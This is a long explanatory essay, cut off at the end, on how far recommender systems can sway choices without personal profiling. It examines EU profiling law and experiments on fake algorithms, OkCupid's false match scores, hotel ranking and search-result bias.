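# Whether recommender systems can influence users without detailed personal profiling

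## What would it mean to influence someone without profiling them?

A recommender system is software that selects, orders or labels items for a person to consider. The items can be films, products, news stories, posts, accounts to follow or routes across a city. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) covers 144 articles on how such systems affect users of social media, online shops, mapping services and generative AI.

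Platforms usually use data about the user to pick items to recommend, but part of their influence doesn't depend on that data. People tend to pay more attention to items near the top of a list, so an operator can get an item chosen more often by moving it up, even if it knows nothing about the users. Influence without profiling, then, is a change in what a person does, thinks or wants, caused by an intervention that would have been the same for anyone else in that person's place.

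### How a recommender system works

Large platforms build a feed in stages, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. A fast first step cuts the whole inventory to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, and the system sorts them by that estimate. "Engagement" means whatever momentary actions the platform counts. YouTube mainly uses expected watching time, while Facebook uses a weighted mix of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. Further rules adjust the order, for instance to stop one prolific account from filling the screen.

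Many platforms also attach a label or a reason to their recommendations. Netflix groups films under headings such as "feel-good comedy dramas", and both Netflix and Spotify have found that explaining a recommendation makes it more persuasive. A platform can also use a label just to tell a viewer that an item suits her, whether or not it has any data about her (claimed personalisation).

Not every part of a ranking depends on the user. Around 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers wrote by hand. It combined an affinity score, which estimated how much the user wanted to hear from the poster, with a weight for the type of item and a discount for its age. The weight for item type was the same for everybody, so it lifted photos above plain text without using the viewer's profile.

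### What a system can know about its user

| Information about the user | Example | Profiling in EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A news site puts the same story first for every visitor | No |
| Context, such as the time or the page | A shop shows sleeping bags to anyone who opens a page for tents | Generally no |
| Clicks in the current session | A visitor without an account watches two cooking clips and gets a third | Probably, if an identifier links the clicks to the visitor |
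| Demographic group | A music service offers a new user aged 19 what other 19-year-olds play | Yes, when the aim is to predict that user's tastes |
| Long history | A video app ranks clips by four years of one person's viewing | Yes |
| Inferred traits, or a model of how the person responds | A shop infers that a customer gives in to countdown timers and shows her one | Yes |

A user model is whatever a system stores or infers about one person and uses to predict that person's behaviour. A system that uses session clicks, or anything below them in the table, therefore has a user model.

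The amount of data a system holds is a poor guide to how much it profiles each user. Amazon's early recommender used a "customers who bought this also bought that" technique. On a product page, this required a very large record of other people's purchases, but the only thing it used about the current visitor was the page she had open. On the homepage, the system gathered the same lists for every item she had previously viewed or bought, so the recommendations depended on her history.

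Demographic data matter most when a user has just joined, and matter less as behaviour accumulates. This happens quickly. In a calculation from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, at 20 seconds a video and skipping half, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Such a record can reveal traits that nobody asked the user about. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the service seemed to choose thumbnails by race, with Black users seeing a picture of two minor Black characters from a film. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Both statements can be true, since an algorithm can reconstruct something close to race from viewing history. A company that intends to use "only history" may therefore be using inferred traits as well.

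### Where the legal line falls

Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law, defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". This includes analysing or predicting a person's interests, preferences, behaviour, health, economic situation or movements. The UK version has the same wording, which appears in *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, a guide from the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

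The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party of European regulators, now replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), split this definition into three elements. The processing must be automated, though it can involve some human input. It must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate something about a person. A front page that is identical for all visitors lacks at least the third element, and a shop that puts sleeping bags beside tents usually does too. Using context is harder to distinguish from profiling when that context includes a phone's location.

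Whether sorting people into demographic groups counts as profiling depends on the purpose. The Article 29 Working Party did not count it as profiling when a business sorts its customers by age or gender to get an overview of its clientele, because the business draws no conclusion about any individual. A music service that sorts people by age to guess what one of them wants to hear does draw such a conclusion. A system that uses long user histories and inferred traits is almost certainly profiling, since the Working Party described profiling as often creating "new" personal data that the people concerned never supplied.

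Clicks within a single session are the hardest case. The GDPR, in the copy hosted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines personal data to include information about people who can be identified through "an online identifier", so a cookie may be enough to make the clicks personal data. The Working Party uses speeding fines to illustrate the borderline of profiling. A fine based purely on camera evidence does not necessarily involve profiling, while one that depends on the driver's habits over time does. Two clicks on cooking clips fall between these cases, but a system that uses them to predict what an identifiable visitor will like next seems to meet all three elements of profiling.

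Whether the visitor is identifiable can depend on who holds the data. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation under which, as Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A supplier that runs recommendations on a shop's instructions could not use this distinction to treat the shop's personal data as anonymous, because the draft gives a processor the same standing as its client. The definition of personal data may also change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included a change to it, which the EDPB strongly opposed in February 2026, saying it would significantly narrow the concept, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*.

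Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender that does not use profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), final since September 2026, add that platforms should present the options equally, should not nudge users towards the profiled one, and should stop collecting data for profiling while the other is active. A feed without profiling still shows items in some order, so any influence that comes from an item's position remains.

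### A choice, a belief, a preference

Suppose a streaming site puts a documentary at the top of its page, and a viewer who would have picked a comedy watches the documentary instead. Her choice has changed, and her belief about the film may change too, if she comes to think better of it than she otherwise would have. Either change can happen without the other, because people watch what is in front of them without expecting much of it, and they also form a high opinion of films they never see.

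Neither change shows what she will want next month. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that persists after the recommendation is gone, so to find one, a researcher has to remove the recommendation, wait, and measure again. Even then, a change in belief can look like a change in preference. A viewer who discovers a good director and seeks out the director's other films may have the same taste as before but know more about which films suit it.

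Manipulation is, roughly, influence that gets round a person's own judgement, for instance by covert or deceptive means.

### The untargeted effect and the gain from profiling

The share of influence that needs no profile has an exact definition. Let *a* stand for an intervention that the operator could use, such as putting an item first, and let *X* stand for a person's type, meaning everything about her that could make a difference to how she reacts. Write t(a, X) for the effect of intervention *a* on a person of type *X*: the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. E[ ] is the average over all users. Then:

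Untargeted effect = max over a of E[t(a, X)]

Gain from profiling = E[max over a of t(a, X)] − max over a of E[t(a, X)]

The two expressions in the second line differ only in the order of the steps. With a single intervention for everyone, the operator averages each candidate's effect over the population and then picks the one with the best average. With tailoring, the operator picks the best intervention for each person and then averages the effects.

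A hypothetical site wants more people to watch a particular documentary. It can put the film first (intervention A) or mark it as popular (intervention B). A raises the chance of watching by 10 percentage points for 60% of users and by 2 points for the rest, while B raises it by 1 point for the first group and 9 points for the second.

| | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
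| A for everyone | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B for everyone | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |
| The better one for each person | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

The best single choice is A, with an untargeted effect of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points. Tailoring yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 points, so profiling adds 2.8. It is correct to say either that profiling improves on the untargeted effect by 41% or that 71% of the achievable influence was there without any profile, though the two descriptions leave rather different impressions.

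If B's effect on the second group were 1.5 points instead of 9, A would be the better intervention for everyone, the tailored policy would be to show everyone A, and the gain from tailoring would be zero. More generally, if some intervention a* is best for every type, then the maximum of t(a, X) over a equals t(a*, X) for each person, and its average is E[t(a*, X)], which is the untargeted effect. People still differ greatly in how strongly they respond, 10 points against 2, but an operator who can use A on everyone gains nothing from knowing this, because a profile helps only when the best intervention differs from one person to another.

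Doing nothing is also a possible intervention. If A moved 60% of users by 10 points in the intended direction and the rest by 5 points in the opposite direction, showing it to everyone would produce an average gain of 4 points across all users. Showing it only to the first group would raise that average to 6, and the extra 2 points would come entirely from knowing whom to leave alone.

The formula for the gain assumes a perfect profile, so it gives an upper limit. Suppose the system in the first example sorts each user into the right group with probability q. The average effect is 9.6 points if everyone is sorted correctly and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points if everyone is sorted incorrectly, so the expected effect is 1.4 + 8.2q. At 80% accuracy the effect is about 8.0 points, and the gain shrinks from 2.8 to 1.2. Below roughly 66% accuracy, using the profile would be worse than showing A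 to everyone. Real prediction of individuals is often weak. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. The essay attributes this to people being hard to predict, and adds that the algorithms are much more accurate in the aggregate.

Platforms' engagement models estimate how likely someone is to watch, but the formula requires t(a, X), which is how much the intervention changes that likelihood. A devoted fan whose probability of watching rises from 90% to 92% after a recommendation ranks higher on predicted engagement than a casual viewer who goes from 5% to 15%, but the recommendation has a larger effect on the casual viewer (10 percentage points rather than 2).

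### How researchers measure an effect

Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without a recommendation. Researchers therefore use random assignment, letting chance decide who receives the intervention (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits no one has measured, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the intervention's average effect. Platforms constantly run such trials, called A/B tests. Simply comparing people who saw many cooking videos with people who saw few would not isolate the effect of the recommendations, since the first group may have seen more because they already liked cooking.

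Pappalardo and colleagues point out that random assignment has a weakness on social platforms because users affect one another. If the treatment group starts sharing a video, people in the control group see it too, and comparing the groups no longer isolates the treatment's effect. Outside researchers also seldom get access to a platform's users and recommender, and a trial's criteria for admitting participants can limit how far its findings apply to other people.

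When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as a click or a vote, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 20% to 26% is 6 percentage points, or a relative increase of 30%, and headlines tend to report the larger number.

For outcomes on a scale, such as a rating from 0 to 100, many studies report the standardised effect size *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average). If the treatment group rates a film at 56 and the control group at 50, with a standard deviation of 20, then d = 6/20 = 0.3. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With bell-shaped scores, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62% of the treatment group score above the control group's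 average, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. The measure allows comparison between studies that used different scales, but it also depends on how much scores vary within the sample. In a more uniform sample, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 6-point shift would give a *d* of 0.6.

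## Can a fake algorithm with no user data sway votes and dates?

In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021), Ujué Agudo and Helena Matute of the University of Deusto in Bilbao tested how far a recommender can influence people without profiling them. They ran four online experiments in which a made-up algorithm recommended politicians or possible dates. Participants had reason to think the algorithm had analysed their personality, but it ignored everything they told it except, in the dating version, whether they wanted to see men or women.

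### How the fake algorithm worked

Every experiment opened with a dummy personality test, after which all participants received the same report on their character. The report relied on the Forer effect, people's tendency to accept a vague description of themselves as accurate when it appears to be personal. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated the effect in a classroom in the 1940s. It appeared here too, as participants in the first experiment rated the algorithm's accuracy at an average of 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

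Next, participants watched a series of faces for one second each. They read in the instructions that this would help the system find the candidates who suited them best. Finally, they saw eight faces, one at a time, and rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to vote for or message each person. Four were targets, which the algorithm was promoting, and four were controls. Each face was a target for some participants and a control for others, so a few unusually attractive faces could not produce the result.

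Agudo and Matute promoted the targets in two ways. In the explicit version, each target carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility" while the participant rated it. The covert version had no badge, but the four target faces had already appeared several times in the earlier series, among faces that appeared once. This uses the mere-exposure effect, in which people like something more just because they have encountered it before. Agudo and Matute set up their test using a 1989 review by Robert Bornstein, which reported that the effect is largest with one to nine exposures. "Covert" means only that nothing identified the repetition as a recommendation. The researchers spread out the repeats to avoid boring people, but did not try to stop anyone from noticing them.

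Both methods are forms of steering, since the choice of targets did not depend on what suited the participant. The average gap between targets and controls estimates the effect of giving everyone the badge, or everyone the repetition. The untargeted effect in this setting must be at least as large as the larger of these two effects. No group received real personalisation, so the experiments cannot measure the gain from profiling, and Agudo and Matute's expectation that a more sophisticated algorithm would be much more persuasive is a conjecture.

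### What the four experiments found

For the first experiment, researchers recruited 441 people through Twitter, in Spanish, and asked them about politicians. Those who saw badges preferred the faces that had them (*d* = 0.56). If the strength of this preference followed a bell curve across participants, about seven in ten favoured the badged faces, compared with five in ten if the badges had no effect. A comparison group of 222 people saw the same faces without badges and showed no preference (*d* = −0.02).

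The second experiment tested repetition on 218 people, again with politicians. Each target face appeared four times beforehand. Participants then rated the targets 4.45 on average and the controls 4.34 on a nine-point scale, a *d* of 0.11. That *d* comes from dividing the difference by the spread of people's individual differences. The usual definition divides by the spread of the ratings themselves, which gives about 0.08.

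Agudo and Matute reported a p-value of .058 for this result, just above the usual .05 cutoff for significance. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the recommendation had no effect. Theirs is one-sided, meaning it counts only gaps in the predicted direction. The two-sided value, which counts gaps in both directions, is about .116, based on the published test statistic (t = 1.58, the gap divided by its standard error). A one-sided test is defensible when researchers predict the direction in advance, as these did. But they did not label it as one-sided, and their other experiments use two-sided tests, so a reader comparing the p-values would think the second experiment came closer to significance than it did.

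For the third experiment, Agudo and Matute switched to dating and recruited 280 people in English through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. They raised the number of repetitions from four to five, because an earlier study of faces had found no effect with four, and removed the two-second limit on viewing each face. The badge and the repetition each produced a *d* of 0.24. The fourth experiment randomly assigned 400 people to politics or dating and to badge or repetition. It restored the two-second limit and used new photographs.

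| Experiment | Setting and method | People | *d* | Published p | Two-sided p for this comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politics, badge | 219 | 0.56 | < .001 | < .001 |
| 1 | Politics, no recommendation | 222 | −0.02 | .993 | .79 |
| 2 | Politics, repetition | 218 | 0.11 | .058 | .116 |
| 3 | Dating, badge | 94 | 0.24 | .083 | .008 |
| 3 | Dating, repetition | 90 | 0.24 | .003 | < .001 |
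| 3 | Dating, no recommendation | 96 | 0.06 | .982 | .48 |
| 4 | Politics, badge | 100 | 0.49 | < .001 | < .001 |
| 4 | Politics, repetition | 102 | 0.26 | .310 | .024 |
| 4 | Dating, badge | 98 | 0.21 | .097 | .005 |
| 4 | Dating, repetition | 100 | 0.41 | < .001 | < .001 |

The last column is calculated from the published t values. Except in Experiment 2, it differs from the published column because Agudo and Matute corrected for multiple comparisons. Running many tests will produce a few low p-values by chance, so a correction raises every p-value. The published values are consistent with a correction for comparing every pair of averages in an experiment, which means 28 pairs in Experiment 4. Only four of those pairs, target against control in each group, are relevant to whether the recommendations worked.

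The result for the badge in dating depends heavily on how one corrects for multiple comparisons. Correcting only for the relevant comparisons (three in Experiment 3 and four in Experiment 4) gives p-values of about .02 in both experiments. The data suggest that the badge also influenced dating decisions, with an effect about half as large as in politics, although Agudo and Matute concluded otherwise. The effect of repetition in politics remains doubtful under the same correction, with a p-value of about .10.

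### Does politics respond to badges and dating to familiarity?

Agudo and Matute's main claim is that explicit persuasion works better for political decisions and covert persuasion works better for dating decisions. They support it largely by comparing which effects were statistically significant and which were not. This is a weak argument, because two effects can be almost the same size even if only one has a p-value below .05. Supporting the claim requires a direct test of the difference between the two methods.

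Experiment 3 offers little evidence that repetition and the badge differ in their effect. The overall test of whether the gap between targets and controls varied across the three groups (badge, repetition and no recommendation) gave p = .087. The two methods had the same *d*, but the gap in rating points was about 40% larger with repetition. This follows from the t values, 3.72 for repetition and 2.68 for the badge, because they use the same error estimate and come from groups of similar size. With about 90 people per group, a difference that large could easily be due to chance, and a direct comparison of the two methods gives a p of about .43.

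Experiment 4 is better evidence because it is the only one that randomly assigned participants to judge either politicians or dates. Agudo and Matute had also predicted the pattern before running it. In their three-way test, the badge's advantage over repetition differed significantly between politics and dating (p = .018). The two methods were about equally strong on average across both settings, but a different one was stronger in each.

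That test leaves open whether the badge really wins in politics and repetition really wins in dating. The published figures allow a separate check of each. Dividing each t by the square root of its group's size puts the four gaps on a common scale:

| | Badge | Repetition | Difference | Standard error | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.490 | 0.225 | 0.265 | 0.141 | about .06 |
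| Dating | 0.283 | 0.492 | −0.209 | 0.142 | about .14 |

The two differences add up to 0.474 (standard error 0.200), which reproduces the published three-way result, but neither is significant on its own. For politics, the first two experiments provide the missing support. Both used Twitter, Spanish and the same set of photographs, and the badge had a far larger effect than repetition (0.56 against 0.11), though people were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. For dating, Experiment 3 adds almost nothing to the .14. It is reasonable to conclude that this badge affects judgements of politicians more than this amount of repetition does. The data slightly favour the opposite for judgements of dates, but that is still a guess.

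Even the political result comes from testing only one badge and one schedule of repetition. With a less conspicuous badge or nine repetitions instead of five, repetition might have influenced votes more than the badge, and Agudo and Matute accept that covert persuasion could work in politics under other settings. They suggest that people treat dating as a matter of taste but voting as a more objective matter, on which an algorithm's advice seems relevant. This explanation would be more convincing if participants had known the politicians' parties or programmes. They saw only a face for two seconds, which is not obviously a more objective basis for choosing a politician than for choosing a date.

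Even if the crossover is real, it gives an operator no reason to profile users. The operator only has to know whether its site is for politics or dating to choose the badge for politicians or repetition for dates. In Experiment 4, the better method had a *d* of 0.49 in politics and 0.41 in dating, and both effects came from treating everyone in that setting alike.

The paper also contains a few slips that don't change its argument. Experiments 2 and 3 have identical age and gender figures, although they recruited participants through different channels. The stated 0.7% of participants with unknown gender is impossible in a sample of 218. In the main table for Experiment 4, one p-value appears as .078, but its test statistic implies about .78.

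### Did the participants have to believe in the algorithm?

Everyone in all four experiments received the false personality report, including the people who never saw a recommendation. The study can therefore show how a badge affects people who have been given reason to trust the algorithm, but not whether the badge needs that trust to work. The badge could have worked in several ways. It made four faces stand out, implied that an expert system approved of them, and presented them as a good match for this participant. It also gave a fairly clear hint of what the researchers hoped to see, and some people act on such hints.

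Separating these explanations would require more experimental groups. Half the participants could skip the personality test, and half of each group could see a badge that says "recommended" instead of one that promises compatibility. If the badge had the same effect in all four combinations, any conspicuous label would work, even without a claim of personalisation. If the effect appeared only when participants took the test and saw the promise, the operator could influence users without having data about them, but only if they believed it had some.

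In that second case, the influence would depend indirectly on real profiling. People find it plausible that a dating site has worked out who suits them because dating sites do collect answers and compute matches. A site that computes nothing can exploit that expectation, as the fake algorithm did with a few questions and one standard report.

Repetition probably depends less on this belief. Robert Zajonc's experiments in the 1960s, and many since, found that repeated exposure makes people like things more, even when they don't recognise what they have seen before. But in Agudo and Matute's version, the people who saw repeated faces had also received the report and been told that the viewing phase would help find candidates for them. We don't know whether repetition would have worked equally well on people who hadn't been told that story.

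Participants only stated how willing they were to vote for or date people who did not exist, and they did so within seconds of seeing the badge. Agudo and Matute respond to the criticism that the task was unrealistic by pointing out that the lack of consequences applied equally to targets and controls, so it cannot explain the gap between them. It may still have made the gap bigger, because a person with nothing at stake and only a face to go on has little reason to ignore a badge. Without a later measurement, the results also cannot show whether preferences shifted.

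### OkCupid's false match percentages

The dating site OkCupid had already tried something similar on real users. It asks members questions about themselves and shows each pair a "match percentage". Malysz (2016) explains the calculation in *OKCupid*. Each user says how they would like a partner to answer and how much the question matters, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". The site works out what share of the available points each person earns from the other, then multiplies the two shares and takes a root. The percentage therefore comes from a user model, and OkCupid tested what happens when it shows users a false percentage.

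In the company blog post *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder (2014) wrote that the site told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%. He wanted to know whether the algorithm worked only because people believed in it. The site later told good matches that they were bad, and it gave users the correct figures afterwards. Wade (2014), in *Does Homogamy Matter*, adds that the full version covered pairs with true matches of 30%, 60% and 90%. The site showed each pair one of those numbers at random, so the number was wrong two-thirds of the time.

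Among pairs with a true match of 30%, the chance of a first message rose from 14.2% to 16.9% when the site displayed 90%, as Malysz reports. The chance that a first message led to a conversation, which OkCupid defined as an exchange of four messages, rose from about 10% to 17%. Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014) gives 16% for good matches that the site presented as bad ones, and Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures* gives 20% for good matches with an honest label. Together these make a small table of the chance that a first message became a conversation:

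| | Site displays 30% | Site displays 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| True match 90% | 16% | 20% |

Displaying a 90% match instead of 30% added 7 percentage points for bad matches and 4 for good ones. A true match of 90% instead of 30% was associated with 6 extra points when the displayed match was 30% and 3 when it was 90%. On these figures, the increase from displaying a good match was slightly larger than the increase associated with an actual good match, and each alone was more than half of the increase with both. Rudder's own summary was that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

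OkCupid randomized the displayed number but not the true match, so that comparison is weaker evidence for the true match's effect. Malysz notes that the site always shows the lowest figure consistent with the answers it has, so two people who share only two answered questions can't score above 50%. Pairs with a true match of 90% must have answered many of the same questions, and people who fill in long questionnaires may be keener to talk. Some of the 3 to 6 points may reflect that enthusiasm rather than compatibility.

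The false label also changed who sent first messages, so the conversation rates under the two labels describe somewhat different sets of people. Multiplying the first-message rate by the conversation rate for each label avoids this problem. If 14.2% of badly matched pairs exchanged a first message under an honest label and 10% of those went on to talk, about 1.4% of pairs had a conversation. Under the false label, the figure is 16.9% × 17%, or about 2.9%. The false label therefore roughly doubled the share of pairs that had a conversation, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points.

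The sample may be too small to support any of this. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, Rudder mentioned "five-hundred or so people who sent messages". If each person sent one message, and the messages fell evenly across the nine combinations of true and displayed match, each combination had about 55. The difference between 10% and 17% would then have a standard error of more than 6 points. Even if all 500 messages fell in the four combinations above, the standard error would be more than 4 points. A gap of 7 points could arise by chance in either case. Rudder says exchanges of contact information seemed to follow the same pattern, though the data were noisier.

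OkCupid's users had much more than a face to judge by. Wade points out that they could read the profile and the other person's answers, so a bad match should have been easy to discover. But they may not have read closely. In another test from the same post, OkCupid hid the text of some profiles and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of the impression a profile made. Users who only glanced at a photograph and a match percentage would have been in a somewhat similar position to Agudo and Matute's participants.

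Rudder also claimed that the suggestion makes people "actually like each other". Four messages are weak evidence of liking. The site measured whether people kept writing, and someone who trusts the site may write to a dull correspondent for a while because the number was high. The test also doesn't show how a false number would work on a site with no record of giving true ones. Rudder says of the extra first messages that OkCupid teaches its users to write to good matches.

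In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), Rudder described the false number as a "random recommendation" against which the company could check its real one. The result of that check was mildly reassuring, because honest labels on good matches did best. It also suggests why a company should run such a check. If OkCupid had looked only at how often its 90% matches led to conversations, it would have credited its algorithm with an effect that came partly from the label.

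### Studies that vary only the claim

The cleanest way to test the effect of claimed personalisation is to give everyone the same thing and tell only some of them that it is personalised. Later studies have come close to this, though mostly in health. People seem willing to believe the claim. *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants were told that an app would recommend activities to suit them, but the activities were selected at random. Participants believed the selection was based on their personality traits. The main groups differed in the supposed source of the tailoring (a questionnaire or the user's data) and in how much autonomy the app gave them, so comparing these groups would not isolate the effect of the claim itself.

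Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, isolated the effect of claiming personalisation in a randomised controlled trial on pain. Every participant received a sham treatment, and presenting it as personalised increased the placebo effect. This is direct evidence that a claim of personal fit can have an effect without any tailoring. However, pain is unusually responsive to expectation, and a patient hoping for relief is in a different position from a user choosing between eight faces.

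A planned trial will apply the same idea to software. Its protocol, *Optimizing expectations in an internet- and mobile-based intervention for depression*, describes a six-module programme that is identical for all participants. One arm will read that the study team has picked the most suitable components based on their earlier answers, and the other will read that they are getting an established version. The personalised arm will also get a metaphor about a key fitting a lock, and a picture of a key beside the exercises in every module. If that arm does better, the metaphor and pictures may explain some of the difference, because the standard arm will not see them. The trial will also measure how people respond to a programme they have already received, whereas a recommender's badge has to influence which item they pick.

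## Do rank, popularity and displayed ratings move choices when they are not based on the user?

The badge in Agudo and Matute's experiments and OkCupid's false percentages both implied something about the user, but many signals on an ordinary website do not. An item's position in a list, a song's download count and a film's average rating can be the same for every visitor. Experiments have found that all three affect what people do, though the effect on what people look at is often much clearer than the effect on what they choose.

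### Rank

A hotel might get more clicks at the top of a list because looking at it there takes less effort. In a standard model of search, from the economist Martin Weitzman, a shopper whose best find so far is worth *u* to her will look at another hotel, whose value *V* she doesn't yet know, only if

E[max(V − u, 0)] > c

where *c* is the cost of looking, in time and bother. The left side is the average improvement she can expect. A worse hotel counts as zero, because she can always go back to the earlier one. If *c* rises as she moves down the page, she will look at fewer of the hotels near the bottom. Alternatively, she may assume that the site puts good hotels first, so that a high rank makes her expect a higher *V*.

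Click counts from a normal travel site can't measure the effect of rank, because the site puts the hotels most likely to sell at the top. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used data from an experiment in which Expedia showed some visitors its usual ranking and others a list in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013, about 31% of them with a random list.

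On the random lists, the average hotel got a click about 4% of the times it appeared. Hotels in the first five positions had a click rate 6.2 percentage points higher than those in position 21 or later, after adjustment for price, stars, reviews and location. The advantage fell to 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20.

Rank also affected sales. Each step down the list reduced a hotel's chance of being booked by 0.012 percentage points. The average hotel on a random list was booked about 0.3% of the times it appeared. If the effect is linear, moving a hotel down ten places would reduce its chance of being booked by 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 40% of that average.

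But once a visitor had clicked on a hotel, its position made no measurable difference to whether she booked it. About 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the rate for the top five positions was within about half a percentage point of the rate for the bottom ones, allowing for sampling error. Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top sold better even after a click. Ursu attributes this difference to the usual ranking putting more relevant hotels first, which makes position seem to have a larger effect than it does.

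The simplest interpretation is that rank affects purchases by determining which hotels people examine. But Expedia randomised the positions, not the clicks, and a visitor who scrolls to position 25 and clicks may have seen a hotel she particularly liked. That would raise the purchase rate among people who click on hotels near the bottom, and could hide a small direct effect of rank on buying.

Ursu also tested whether people click on the top hotels because they expect them to be better. Expedia often places an advert for an unnamed discounted hotel in position 5, which pushes the fifth hotel down a place without changing the hotels' order. Visitors were less likely to click on the displaced hotel, even though the advert gave them no reason to think it was worse. This suggests that the effort of looking down the list affects what people click on, although the advert may also have drawn some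 attention away from the hotel beneath it.

The published version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) estimates that the average effect of one position is equivalent to $1.92, down from $2.64 in the dissertation. Earlier estimates, from studies without random rankings, were as high as $35. The effect of one position is small relative to the average room price of $160 a night, but it can add up over a long list. The data also exclude people who clicked on nothing, so they can't show how many people left because the list was random.

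### Search results and undecided voters

Search rankings could also affect beliefs, if they lead people to read one side of an argument. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants gave their preferences after reading brief descriptions of the candidates, and again after researching the election on a mock search engine. Every group had access to the same web pages, but the search engine put pages favouring one candidate at the top for some participants, pages favouring the rival at the top for others, and a mixture at the top for a control group.

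The American participants judged candidates from an Australian election, about whom they knew very little. The fifth experiment was more realistic because it recruited Indian voters during the 2014 national election, and the shift there was smaller.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* is best known for its claim that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". Epstein's group's main measure, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of people who intend to vote for the favoured candidate, so a 20% shift does not mean that a fifth of the undecided voters changed their minds. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from the same group, also uses this measure.

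Suppose 50 of 100 undecided voters lean towards a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards. Vote manipulation power is the gain divided by the initial number of supporters, so it is 10/50, or 20%, although the candidate has gained only 10 percentage points. If only 20 people had leaned towards the candidate at first, a gain of 4 would also count as 20%. But in a two-candidate race, each person who switches changes the margin by two votes, so the gain from 50 to 60 turns a tie into a 20-vote lead.

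Epstein has also said that the shift can reach 80% in some demographic groups. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticized both figures and how widely newspapers had repeated them. The 80% figure is an especially unreliable general guide, because among many small groups a few will show very large shifts by chance.

Epstein and his collaborators have repeated the basic result several times. *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016) reported one replication at a conference. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reported three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. The shift in its replication was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the experiment it copied. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein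 and Li, 2024) tested opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality instead of elections, using people without strong views on these topics. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (Epstein and Flores, 2024) tested the order of videos on a simulated YouTube with 1,463 American voters.

The 2025 paper reports experiments on repeated exposure. In the first, with 202 people, one biased search produced a shift of 11.5%. In a separate group who did three searches, the shift was 14.3% after the first and 22.6% after the third. If half the participants favoured the promoted candidate at the start, a 22.6% shift is a gain of about 11 percentage points. This experiment suggests that the effect accumulates over a session, but doesn't show that it lasts after people stop seeing biased results.

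In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, another group (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Changes in attitude did not differ with the order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they read.

The two findings may be compatible. A biased order gives people one-sided information if they read only the top few results, but it has little effect if they read further down. This would match the Expedia data, where position affected what people examined but had no detectable effect after that. It would also mean that the mock search engine experiment measured how persuasive the web pages were as well as the effect of rank, and that ranking less persuasive pages would presumably have changed fewer votes.

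### Popularity

A download count shows what other people chose, and following it can be reasonable. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a busy restaurant because she assumes the crowd knows more than she does. But the people in the crowd may have reasoned the same way.

This makes popularity hard to study outside an experiment. A song may top the charts because it is better than the others or because early luck attracted more listeners, and nobody can rerun history to find out which. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this by running the same music market several times in parallel. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs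 and download any they liked.

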